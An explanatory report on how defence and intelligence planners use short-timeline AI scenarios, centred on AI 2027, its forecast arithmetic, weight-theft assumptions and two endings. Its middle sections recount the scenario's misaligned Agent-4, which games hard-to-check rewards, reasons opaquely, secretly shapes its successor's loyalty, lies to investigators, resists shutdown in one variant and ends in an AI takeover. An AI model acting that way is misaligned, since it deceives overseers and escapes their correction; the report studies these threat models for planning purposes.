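# How short-timeline AI scenarios are used in security planning

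## What short-timeline AI scenarios are and why planners need them or distrust them

A short-timeline AI scenario is a detailed account of how AI could match and then exceed human experts within about five years. In AI forecasting, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability, and people call it short if it puts substantial probability on the next five years or so. Security planners read these scenarios because they describe espionage and arms races as well as AI research. These planners work in defence ministries, intelligence agencies and some companies, where they decide what needs protecting, from whom, and by when.

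The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and founded the AI Futures Project after leaving it in 2024, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems take over its research during 2027. A Chinese rival steals one model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI, which are enough to copy it) and tries to keep up. The story has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". In November 2025 Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note saying that they did not know when such AI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and that their median dates were somewhat later, by four years in one author's case.

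### Scenarios, forecasts and other statements about the future

A forecaster commits to a number that anyone can check later. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%. The example comes from Pierre Wack's *Scenarios* (1985), an account of planning at the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell.

Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, defined a scenario as an attempt to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". For example, Shell's planners wrote one in 1972 in which oil-exporting countries hold back production because they already earn more than they can usefully spend, and prices jump as a result. Planners can use a scenario without believing it is the most likely future. Cass-Beggs and da Mota (2026), in *AI National Security Scenarios*,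 a report on a workshop with Canadian officials, ask readers to set likelihood aside temporarily and consider what would follow if the events happened.

A worst case, by contrast, is meant to show how much a country may have to cope with. The British government writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each major risk, and a methods document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) requires it to be a "challenging yet plausible manifestation of the risk". For a pandemic, the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) assumes that up to half the population falls ill with symptoms, and puts the likelihood at 5–25%. A hospital planner can use that scenario to estimate how many beds would be needed without an account of where the virus came from.

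Planning assumptions are statements that planners treat as true so that they can plan. Before COVID-19, the British government assumed that a plan for pandemic influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases. The Cabinet Office, which runs the national risk register, has since made the pandemic scenario more general. Planners can easily make such assumptions without noticing. A ministry that orders equipment for the 2030s and never discusses advanced AI is assuming that AI will not change the threat much before the equipment arrives.

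A scenario's author decides what the president does, whereas in a wargame somebody plays the president and may do something the author never thought of. OpAnalytics, a guide to operational analysis, gives the example of Fred Friendly's hypotheticals on American public television, a civilian counterpart of the military's seminar game. The producers researched an issue and wrote a scenario for the participants to discuss. Security staff usually call such a discussion a tabletop exercise. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, so it is partly a record of what players did.

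*AI 2027* does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It has the form of a scenario, but its stated "goal is predictive accuracy", which is a forecaster's aim. In an interview for AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the authors wrote down what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as the date and the government's involvement. They then had to fill in details they knew were individually improbable. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs in the story acquire.

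A scenario with many steps is unlikely to come true in full, even if each step is likely. If ten independent steps are each 80% likely, the chance that all of them happen is about one in nine. So a planner should not cite a particular theft or month from *AI 2027* as a prediction, or reject the whole scenario because one such detail looks far-fetched.

### From nuclear war to the price of oil

Herman Kahn is widely credited with originating scenario planning, according to *Scenario planning*, a short history by SRI, the research institute that helped to formalise the technique. Kahn, a physicist and mathematician, joined the RAND Corporation, then the research arm of the US Air Force, in 1947. He had to think about a kind of war that nobody had fought, and Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn* notes that this favoured theory over experience. The Hudson Institute's *Herman Kahn*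 says his work at RAND on strategic air forces inspired his book *On Thermonuclear War*.

Kahn wrote that scenarios could serve as artificial case histories where real history was missing. They also forced an analyst to work through details that abstract argument lets one skip, including the points where a single decision changes the course of events. But he warned that they may do "little or nothing for the possibilities they do not focus on". Critics objected that only a paranoid mind could dream up such plots, and Kahn replied that planners are responsible for the ways things go wrong. Critics also objected that stories so far from reality might mislead. He answered that a scenario "is not used as a predictive device", and asked how anyone could be sure that it had departed from a reality nobody yet knew.

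That last answer is weaker than it looks, because it would excuse almost any story. Kahn partly concedes this when he directs critics to the particular scenario instead of the method. *AI 2027* also can't use this answer, because it was intended as a prediction.

Wack came across Kahn's approach while working for Shell in France. He objected to forecasts because managers learn to trust them while tomorrow resembles today, as it usually does, and are then misled when the world changes. His own first scenarios combined two obvious uncertainties (whether there would be much natural gas or little, and whether France would open its oil market) into four futures, but he found that they gave managers nothing to act on.

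It helped to separate what was still uncertain from what was already on its way. If heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, Wack wrote, one knows that the flood will reach the towns downstream within days. Similarly, demand for Middle Eastern oil was climbing fast while the countries with the largest reserves had little reason to pump faster. Shell's planners then wrote out what would have to happen for business to go on as usual. One result, which they called the "three miracles" scenario, required enough new oil in every region at once, exporters willing to deplete their fields to suit their customers, and no accident or war that called for spare capacity, since no spare capacity would exist.

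Shell's 1972 scenarios had placed the oil shock in 1975, but it came in the autumn of 1973. The planners were wrong about the date but right about the mechanism, which mattered more for decisions about long-lived refineries and tankers. By Wack's account, though, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios in the months after hearing them, and only the embargo persuaded the remaining doubters. The management magazine strategy+business reports the same difficulty at most companies that write scenarios. Wack concluded that his real task was to change how managers pictured their market, and the Harvard Business Review (2013) agreed that Shell's practice had never really been about predicting the future.

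### The milestones

AI forecasters need to define the milestone they are predicting. The usual one is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual tasks, but definitions vary so much that two people who predict AGI in the same year may expect different things. The AI Futures Project therefore uses narrower milestones, mostly about AI research itself, on the theory that once AI speeds up its own development, other capabilities will follow.

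| Milestone | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks |

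The wording in the top two rows follows the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Both tests depend on a choice that no company is likely to face in such a pure form, so outsiders will have to judge from indirect signs. For superintelligence, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines "far better" as a lead over the best humans that is twice their lead over the median professional. *AI 2027* uses an older first milestone, the "superhuman coder", which must do the best human coder's job faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. Its dates are directly comparable with later ones only if the milestone is the same.

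The takeoff is the period in which AI speeds up its own development, from automating research to superintelligence. Progress towards it is often measured by time horizon and uplift. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the output of human workers. It usually overstates the effect on overall AI progress, because research also needs computing power for experiments. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of a model run at about fifty times human thinking speed, but the company's algorithms improve only about fifty times faster than they otherwise would.

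### Most likely year, median year and the whole distribution

Suppose a forecaster gives some milestone a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and divides the remaining 43% between later years and never. The most likely single year, or mode, is 2027, though the forecaster thinks it 80% likely that the milestone will not arrive that year. The median of the same forecast, the date by which the chance reaches one half, falls in 2030.

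AI forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape, with a peak in the near future and a long tail. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The group wrote that post because several newspapers had compared the old mode, 2027, with a new median. As of January 2026, Kokotajlo's median was December 2030. Comparing that with 2027 suggests a delay of nearly four years, but his median had moved by about two and a half.

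A planner learns more from a forecast's whole distribution than from any single date in it. In December 2025 Lifland put a 10% chance on an Automated Coder by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032, and a 10% chance on its arriving after 2085. To a planner who saw only the 2032 median, this could seem like a problem for the next government, even though the same forecast gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder within about eighteen months. Lifland has since moved to earlier dates.

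### Lead time

Lead time is the time between deciding on a protective measure and having it working. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that major American weapon programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The GAO expects that average to rise. The Pentagon also has a faster route, intended to take five years, but 18 of 40 programmes that used it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, which tends to cause delays.

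*AI 2027* puts the superhuman coder in March 2027 and superintelligence nine months later, in December. It also treats a pace up to five times slower as plausible, which would stretch the nine months to three years and nine months, still less than the rapid route allows. Others may expect a gentler takeoff, and in December 2025 Lifland himself gave a 40% chance that the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take three years or more. But if a ministry waits for the first milestone before ordering anything that takes years to deliver, the order will probably arrive after the period it was meant for.

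Weapon programmes are at the slow end of the range. A company can change who may log in to a server within days, but a data centre able to keep out a foreign intelligence service requires a construction project. Planners should estimate a lead time for each measure, then read the distribution at the date when that measure would be ready. With the invented figures above, a defence that starts working at the end of 2029 has a 47% chance of being too late.

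The best reason for taking short timelines seriously is that it would be imprudent to be unprepared for AGI within five years, even if one reasonably doubts that it will come that soon. Cass-Beggs and da Mota make this argument, and it is sound, but a finance ministry cannot use it to decide how much to spend.

Planners also have good reasons to distrust these scenarios. The forecast dates change faster than any programme can adjust. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its authors' timelines had hardly changed, and Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, the November update reported that all its authors thought one would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The November update also calls for a pause, or at least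 a substantial slowing, of frontier AI development. That policy view is a reason to check the calculation before relying on the forecast, though it does not make the forecast wrong.

In 1973 Shell's planners examined the opposite mistake, preparing too early, by adding two "phantom" scenarios in which the oil shock came 5 or 15 years late. They used these to measure how much the company would regret having prepared. The delays matched the time it took to bring a new oil facility into service and the time it took to pay it off. A planner can do the same with AI by asking what a measure would have cost, and what good it would have done, if nothing dramatic happened until 2032 or 2042. Some measures pass this test easily. Hardening government networks against cyberattack, for example, is a no-regrets measure because it is worth doing whether advanced AI arrives early, late or not at all.

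A planner who receives *AI 2027* or a similar scenario therefore needs to examine it before spending much money on it. The first step is to identify the few assumptions the scenario depends on. The planner then checks how its date was calculated and how well that date has held up against objections and events, compares the scenario with other possible futures, and runs an exercise to see how officials behave inside it. Only after this does the planner choose security measures, each with its lead time and a trigger, meaning an observable event that starts it. Ministers have a larger choice to make, between racing rival countries, deterring them and slowing down together with them. Finally, the planner finds out what armed forces, agencies and AI companies, which have had *AI 2027* to read since the spring of 2025, have done with such scenarios and what they have ignored.

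## Taking a scenario apart: the structure and assumptions of AI 2027

A planner can break *AI 2027* into steps and judge each one separately. Growth in computing power lets AI automate coding and then AI research, and automated research leads to superintelligence within months. Meanwhile, China steals a model, the US government takes a role inside the leading company, and the AIs acquire goals that nobody intended. A committee then has to decide whether to continue. These steps rest on very different kinds of evidence, partly because of how the authors wrote the story.

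### How the authors wrote it

The authors started from the present and kept asking "what would happen next". They wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then continued one period at a time until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. More than 100 people gave feedback. Lifland told AXRP that the work began in early 2024, over a year before publication, and that Alexander, a blogger, rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

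By Lifland's account, the numerical forecasts that supplement AI 2027 shaped the story to different degrees. The forecast of computing power came early, and its numbers went straight into the story. The forecasts of timelines and takeoff mostly came later, when moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. They influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise they mainly explained what the authors already thought. The story therefore can't be refuted by an error in the timelines model or confirmed by a better one.

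AI 2027 also rests on less evidence as the scenario goes on. For 2025 and 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up its own development, which the authors call "inherently much less predictable". By October 2027, they are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than themselves, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

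The AI 2027 team wrote the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown from the same starting point, which was harder. Lifland recalled that the team tried to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months were too short to make the AIs safe. They gave up because they could not find geopolitical assumptions that were both sufficient and believable.

### From computing power to superintelligence

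The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* examines bottlenecks in the chip supply chain and projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, or 2.25 times a year. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the stock tripled in 2025, which is faster than the forecast rate.

But more chips in the world do not guarantee larger training runs. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than the one behind GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. The estimate was very uncertain because companies keep such figures secret. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in training compute to slow.

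Taiwan is a larger worry for a defence planner. In the story, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC supplies more than 80% of American AI chips, and Chinese hawks urge action against the island. Yet *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, the supplement that forecasts the story's first milestone, assumes no significant disruption to supply chains, no large catastrophe and no slowdown by governments or companies. Anyone who thinks a Taiwan crisis is likely before 2028 should give the story's whole chain of events a lower probability than that forecast implies.

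In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027 with a model called Agent-3. It runs 200,000 copies, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. AI 2027 bases this forecast mainly on a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR found that the length of coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend kept accelerating, by March 2027 AI would succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take a skilled person years.

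Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique published soon after the scenario, objected that engineers spend much of their time on things other than writing code. An AI that replaces them has to decide how to approach a large project and notice when it is on the wrong track. Lifland answered that AIs would develop this judgement while learning to handle large coding projects, and could then use it in other work. If the judgement turns out to be hard to learn or doesn't carry over, the coding milestone and all later ones are delayed.

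Research also takes what AI 2027 calls research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right lessons from them. The scenario tracks the effect of AI with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 4 when Agent-3 automates coding, 10 in June 2027 and about 50 in September, when Agent-3's successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human. About half of AI progress comes from algorithms and the rest from adding computing power, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about five times faster.

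Sceptics reply that researchers need chips to run experiments, and that faster researchers do not create more chips. Alexander answers in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that smarter researchers use the same chips more efficiently, and that better algorithms have already supplied about half of AI scaling since 2020. Second Thoughts puts the speed-up at 2,500 times by the time superintelligence arrives. It calculates that the AIs could get there by choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times as much from each, avoiding bugs that would have ruined half of them, and using a twenty-fifth of the computing power per experiment, any one of which would be a remarkable achievement. Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, has conceded part of the sceptics' point, telling AXRP that the original timelines model neglected how discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy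 ones, and that the corrected model gives AI a much smaller effect on research before coding is fully automated.

The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates the length of the takeoff by taking the time humans would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help, then dividing it by a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research. The last step goes from an AI vastly better than the best humans at AI research to superintelligence. The forecast estimates that humans would need 95 years for this step and sets the multiplier at 250. That gives about four and a half months, or less if the multiplier keeps rising during the step, while the AI 2027 scenario allows one month.

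However, the 95 years is the middle of an 80% interval that runs from 2.4 years to a million. At the same multiplier, that means anything from three and a half days to 4,000 years. The forecast's range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. These ranges leave open a very fast takeoff, but they are much too wide to support a schedule.

Another objection is that AIs may need real-world practice. Second Thoughts argues that they may not become superhuman at biology or business strategy inside a laboratory, and it uses Waymo as an example. Waymo has spent years testing self-driving cars on real streets, yet nobody there foresaw that its idle cars would honk at each other all night in a San Francisco car park. In the *AI 2027* footnotes, a superintelligence makes up for its lack of experience by reading everything and learning faster than any human, though people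 briefly keep an edge in a few niche skills. For security, the objection probably matters more for designing weapons or commanding troops than for hacking, which an AI can practise on computers all day.

### Theft, government and misaligned AI

In AI 2027, China steals the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027, a month before coding is fully automated. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its best company, DeepCent, is six months behind. Chinese leaders expect only one chance to steal a model, so they have to choose between acting early and waiting for a better one. An insider's login gives the attackers control of about 25 servers. They copy around 4% of the model from each server and have all of it in under two hours.

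*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) bases its account of the theft on five security levels defined by RAND. A company at level 3 can keep out leading criminal groups that spend up to $1 million. Level 5 is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with up to $1 billion and about 1,000 people. OpenBrain is at level 3 when China attacks, and Dean expects that reaching level 5 would take about a year even if the government made it a top priority. In his anonymous poll, security professionals largely agreed that a state would steal a frontier American model before 2030.

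The weak point is that the February theft happens only because OpenBrain has not yet closed many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres. It does so after the theft. A footnote in *AI 2027* describes this as a "relatively quick fix" that does little harm to progress, and a similar theft would then take over three months. Dean explains the delay commercially, arguing that companies gain more from giving staff broad access until their lead becomes valuable enough to protect. That is believable, but a company or government that has read the scenario could decide otherwise.

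Even then, China would have other ways to catch up. An important algorithmic idea may fit into a kilobyte of text, and Dean assumes that about 1,000 employees of a leading American company know enough to pass one on from memory. But stealing weights does not give China more chips, and six months after the theft, DeepCent is still moving at only half of OpenBrain's pace.

The government's role grows with each shock. OpenBrain willingly briefs officials because the executive branch can help with security and red tape, and is the only body that could stop the company. After the theft, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team. By May, anyone working on OpenBrain's models needs a security clearance, and in October officials join company leaders on an Oversight Committee.

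AI 2027 explains in a footnote that no one else steps in because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. This is thin support for such an important assumption. In the scenario, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain by July, and by October Congress is issuing subpoenas and European leaders are demanding a pause. In the slowdown ending, public pressure helps change the outcome.

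Planners outside the United States should look closely at what allies know in AI 2027. OpenBrain has promised to share models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it counts only public release as deployment. The British government therefore knows nothing about Agent-3 while thousands of copies are already working inside the company.

One company with a clear lead also makes the government's job simpler. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the writing began. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely, and told AXRP that he and his co-authors could perhaps have foreseen it. Close rivals would probably keep less hidden from the public and could check one another's power, but they would be racing each other as well as China. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*,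 two competitors are one month behind OpenBrain and Agent-4 resists being shut down, and with these two changes events unfold very differently.

Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. AI 2027 traces this to its training, which mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. When answers are hard to check, OpenBrain cannot distinguish an honest claim from one that only looks honest, so it rewards both. Agent-4 also no longer reasons in English, and neither humans nor older models can follow its thoughts. It has little reason to escape, since OpenBrain owns the chips and keeps giving it more responsibility, including for cybersecurity, so it stays and secretly works to make the next model loyal to Agent-4.

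No trend or calculation supports the link that assumes the AIs become misaligned in the way that chip production supports the first link. Asked how the team decided that the AIs would be misaligned, Lifland said it was probably just "the median view of our team going in", and that he is confused about the odds. AI 2027 also acknowledges that misalignment could be easier or harder to catch than in its story. People would notice it much more easily if the AIs that automate research still think in mostly honest English. But AI 2027 also treats it as very plausible that nobody would catch Agent-4, whereas in the story Agent-4's own predecessor helps to expose it. A planner can reasonably take misalignment seriously without assigning it a single probability.

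### One vote, two endings

In October 2027 a whistleblower leaks the safety team's warnings about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*. Some researchers ask the Oversight Committee to stop using the model. Others answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. The United States and China build large numbers of robot factories and new weapons, then sign a peace deal that their AIs have secretly designed to benefit themselves. In mid-2030, the AI created under the deal kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

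In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that links the copies of Agent-4, questions isolated copies, and catches them telling contradictory lies. It shuts the model down and trains a more transparent one, which speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect the American lead, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct industry, to move most of the other companies' chips to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. Later models are safe and superintelligent, and in 2028 the United States and China make a deal. A small committee of executives and officials ends up controlling the most powerful AI.

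*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Larsen once did safety research, found only the race ending realistic and saw "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending. AI 2027's authors concede much of this. They say the slowdown ending is not a recommendation, and Lifland thinks all of them would agree that the people in it could not be very confident of success. They later made their own proposal in *AI 2040*, which calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

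Both endings include an arms race, so the vote matters less for military planning than its place in the story suggests. Even after the slowdown, the president chooses a strategy of "We win, they lose", and both countries build robots for war before they reach a deal.

### Which conclusions need which links

Few security decisions depend on the whole chain. The table sets out what some common conclusions require.

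| Security conclusion | What has to be true | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights from foreign intelligence services | Models become valuable enough for a state to steal | Automated research, rapid takeoff, misalignment |
| Prepare networks for AI-run hacking | Computing power grows and AI gets very good at coding | Theft, rapid takeoff, misalignment |
| Limit what AI may control in military networks | AI is capable enough for armed forces to rely on, and may be misaligned | Theft, rapid takeoff |
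| Obtain information about unreleased models from an ally | Companies use their best models internally and governments keep them secret | Theft, misalignment |
| Prepare for a rival to gain a decisive lead within a year | AI automates coding and research, and takeoff is rapid | Theft, misalignment |
| Prepare for an AI takeover like the one in the race ending | Nearly every link holds, and a close rival discourages caution | Theft, if the rival is close anyway |

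The case for better network defence is the strongest. In the scenario, the training that teaches Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker, more than a year before AI takes over research. A ministry could reject all of the forecasts *AI 2027* makes for 2027 and still need to improve its network defence. The case for preparing for a decisive lead within a year is weaker because it depends on the takeoff, for which *AI 2027* gives its widest range of estimates.

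### Multiplying the links

If a hypothetical scenario has five independent steps, each 80% likely, all five will happen about 33% of the time, but a conclusion that depends on only two particular steps has a 64% chance of being relevant. A planner can therefore think that the whole scenario probably won't happen and still think that a measure based on part of it will probably be needed.

The steps in *AI 2027* are not independent. If AI progress is generally fast, coding, research and takeoff will all tend to arrive early. *AI 2027* assumes something like this, since it would predict a slower takeoff if the superhuman coder came later.

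Suppose the world is equally likely to be "fast" or "slow". Each of the five steps has a 95% chance in a fast world and a 65% chance in a slow one. The average is still 80%, but the chance of all five happening rises from 33% to about 44%. The chance of two particular steps both happening rises only from 64% to 66%. Shared causes therefore make the complete story noticeably more likely but barely change the case for measures that depend on only a few of the steps. If the first three steps happen, the planner also has reason to think the world is fast, and the chance of the fourth rises from 80% to 88%.

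Other steps make each other less likely. A government that takes control early might prevent the theft, and a frightening discovery about misalignment might lead it to stop the research. If two steps each have an 80% chance, the chance of both happening can be as low as 60%, compared with 64% if they are independent.

Suppose an expert gives each of a scenario's five steps an 80% chance. Multiplying these gives the whole scenario a 33% chance, which is correct if each estimate assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. If the expert judged each step on its own, 33% is wrong unless the steps are independent. A planner therefore needs to know which kind of estimate the expert gave before multiplying. Many disagreements about long scenarios may come from people confusing the two.

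### Vivid detail and claims that can be checked

Each added detail makes a scenario less probable or leaves its probability unchanged. China cannot be more likely to steal the weights in February 2027 through 25 servers than to steal them at all. Yet readers can easily find the detailed version more convincing, because it helps them picture how the theft would work. Critics of vivid scenarios worry that they will make officials more confident than the evidence justifies.

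The authors wanted some of this effect. Lifland told AXRP that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, which he considered an advantage. Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that Alexander made the text more entertaining, but that the events remained the team's best guess. He added that most fiction is dangerous to learn from because its writers are not trying to represent reality correctly.

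AI 2027 defends its detail mainly on the grounds that people can check concrete claims. Vague statements about the future are more likely to be true, but people learn little when they are. The scenario commits to dates and numbers, and invites critics to publish their own, to "make it possible to evaluate years later who was right". Lifland and Kokotajlo have since graded the predictions for 2025. Working in detail also helped the authors find gaps in their thinking, as with the longer slowdown that they could not make believable.

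This is a good reason to write detailed scenarios, but it does not fully answer the worry about how people read them. A minister briefed on *AI 2027* forms an impression right away, long before anyone can check the later predictions. The predictions that can be checked first are also mostly extrapolations from existing trends, such as test scores, revenue and spending on chips. If those prove accurate, they will be some evidence about the pace of AI, but very little about whether an AI will deceive its developers or how a committee will vote.

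A planner can reduce the problem by removing details from the scenario before showing it to anyone who controls a budget. The sentence "A foreign state steals the weights of a leading model while the company is still defending itself against criminals" contains everything a security team needs. The team can add back the month, the number of servers and the insider when it wants to test a particular defence.

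## Checking the date: how short timelines are calculated

A planner can redo most AI forecasts with simple arithmetic. The forecaster picks a measure that rises as AI improves, such as the length of the coding tasks AI can complete, then estimates how fast it is rising and what value it would have to reach for the milestone to arrive. The date follows from those figures, and nearly all the disagreement is about what the figures should be.

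### Extrapolating the time horizon

METR's headline time horizon is the length of software task that a model completes successfully half the time. GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, had a time horizon of about 30 seconds, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. In February 2026, METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours.

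If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, it follows a simple formula:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the starting horizon, d is the doubling time and t is the time elapsed. The target date is the starting date plus d times the number of doublings needed to get from H₀ to the target horizon.

If AI will have automated coding once its time horizon reaches a work-year of 2,000 hours, the horizon must grow to 167 times the 12 hours of February 2026. That is about 7.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, this would take about 30 months, until the summer of 2028. At 5.5 months per doubling, it would take about 41 months, until the summer of 2029.

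An error in the starting figure has little effect on the projected date. If the true horizon in February 2026 was only 6 hours, the date is one doubling time later. An error in the doubling time matters more because the calculation uses it seven times. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. With the same start and target, the historical rate gives the spring of 2030 and the 2025 rate gives the autumn of 2028.

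Epoch AI tested whether the recent speed-up was real or just a lucky run of models by fitting several curves to past results and checking how well each one predicted results not used in the fit. Three of the four measures, including METR's time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. The cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. This evidence is a good reason to use the recent rate, but a new training method may speed up progress only once.

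The AI Futures Project uses the horizon at 80% success when it forecasts an Automated Coder, because a company would not replace its engineers with an AI that fails half the time. A model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon, so anyone repeating the calculation has to use the same success rate for the starting horizon and the target horizon.

The target horizon is partly a matter of judgement. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one in April 2026 because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The lower target removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at the four-month doubling time he had also just adopted. He and Lifland had both previously used a doubling time of 5.5 months.

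### Growth faster than exponential

The trend may also bend upwards. Someone who can manage a six-month project can probably manage a year-long one, whereas going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may take new skills. An AI that could complete every task that people can, however long, would have no finite horizon, so a trend that leads to such an AI has to become steeper at some point.

Forecasters allow for this by assuming that each doubling is a little quicker than the last. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the previous one, n doublings take 4 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months. The 7.4 doublings then take 22 months instead of 30, and the date moves from the summer of 2028 to late 2027. Under the same formula, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, the 7.4 doublings take 41 months.

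A few years of noisy results aren't enough to show which of these is right. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing this one setting could move the AI Futures Project model's predicted date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This sensitivity is a serious weakness in any forecast that depends on time horizons.

Forecasters also disagree about what horizon is long enough, since the answer depends on the tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that the 50% horizon was around 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On tasks chosen at random from an AI company's own work, it seemed to be two or three times shorter.

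Applying this to the 12 hours above gives 240 hours for easily checked tasks and 4 to 6 hours for ordinary company work. At four months per doubling, AI would reach 2,000 hours in about a year on the first kind of task and in nearly three years on the second. Engineers do both, so a planner can't use either figure to estimate when a company could do without them. The AI Futures Project itself doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

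### The AI Futures Model

A horizon trend tracks AI's improvement but not its causes. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, simulates those causes. Its main quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a company learns to train an equally good model with a tenth of the computing power, its effective compute rises tenfold, as if it had bought ten times as many chips.

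The model then runs in a loop. Human engineers and AI agents supply the coding labour to set up experiments, which also need chips. The company's research taste determines how much it learns from each experiment. These lessons make its software more efficient, and the extra effective compute produces better AIs, which contribute more labour and better taste to the next round. The first stage of the simulation ends when AI has automated coding. In the second, AI takes over choosing and interpreting experiments, and in the third, the loop continues towards superintelligence.

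Nobody knows the right settings, so each forecaster gives a range for each setting. The computer draws a value from each range, runs the simulation, and repeats this many times. The spread of dates across the runs is the forecast. When the model first appeared, its dates for coding automation were three to five years later than those from the model behind *AI 2027*, largely because it predicted less early help from AI. An August 2026 update also accounted for a company's need to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

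Research taste used to be the hardest part to measure. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI designs experiments and interprets the results when someone else has chosen the problem. In each of eight research tasks, the model proposes experiments and the same separate coding agent carries them out, so a model can't score well merely by being a good programmer. The score is a multiplier on computing power, so a model that matches a human expert with half the experimental computing power scores 2.

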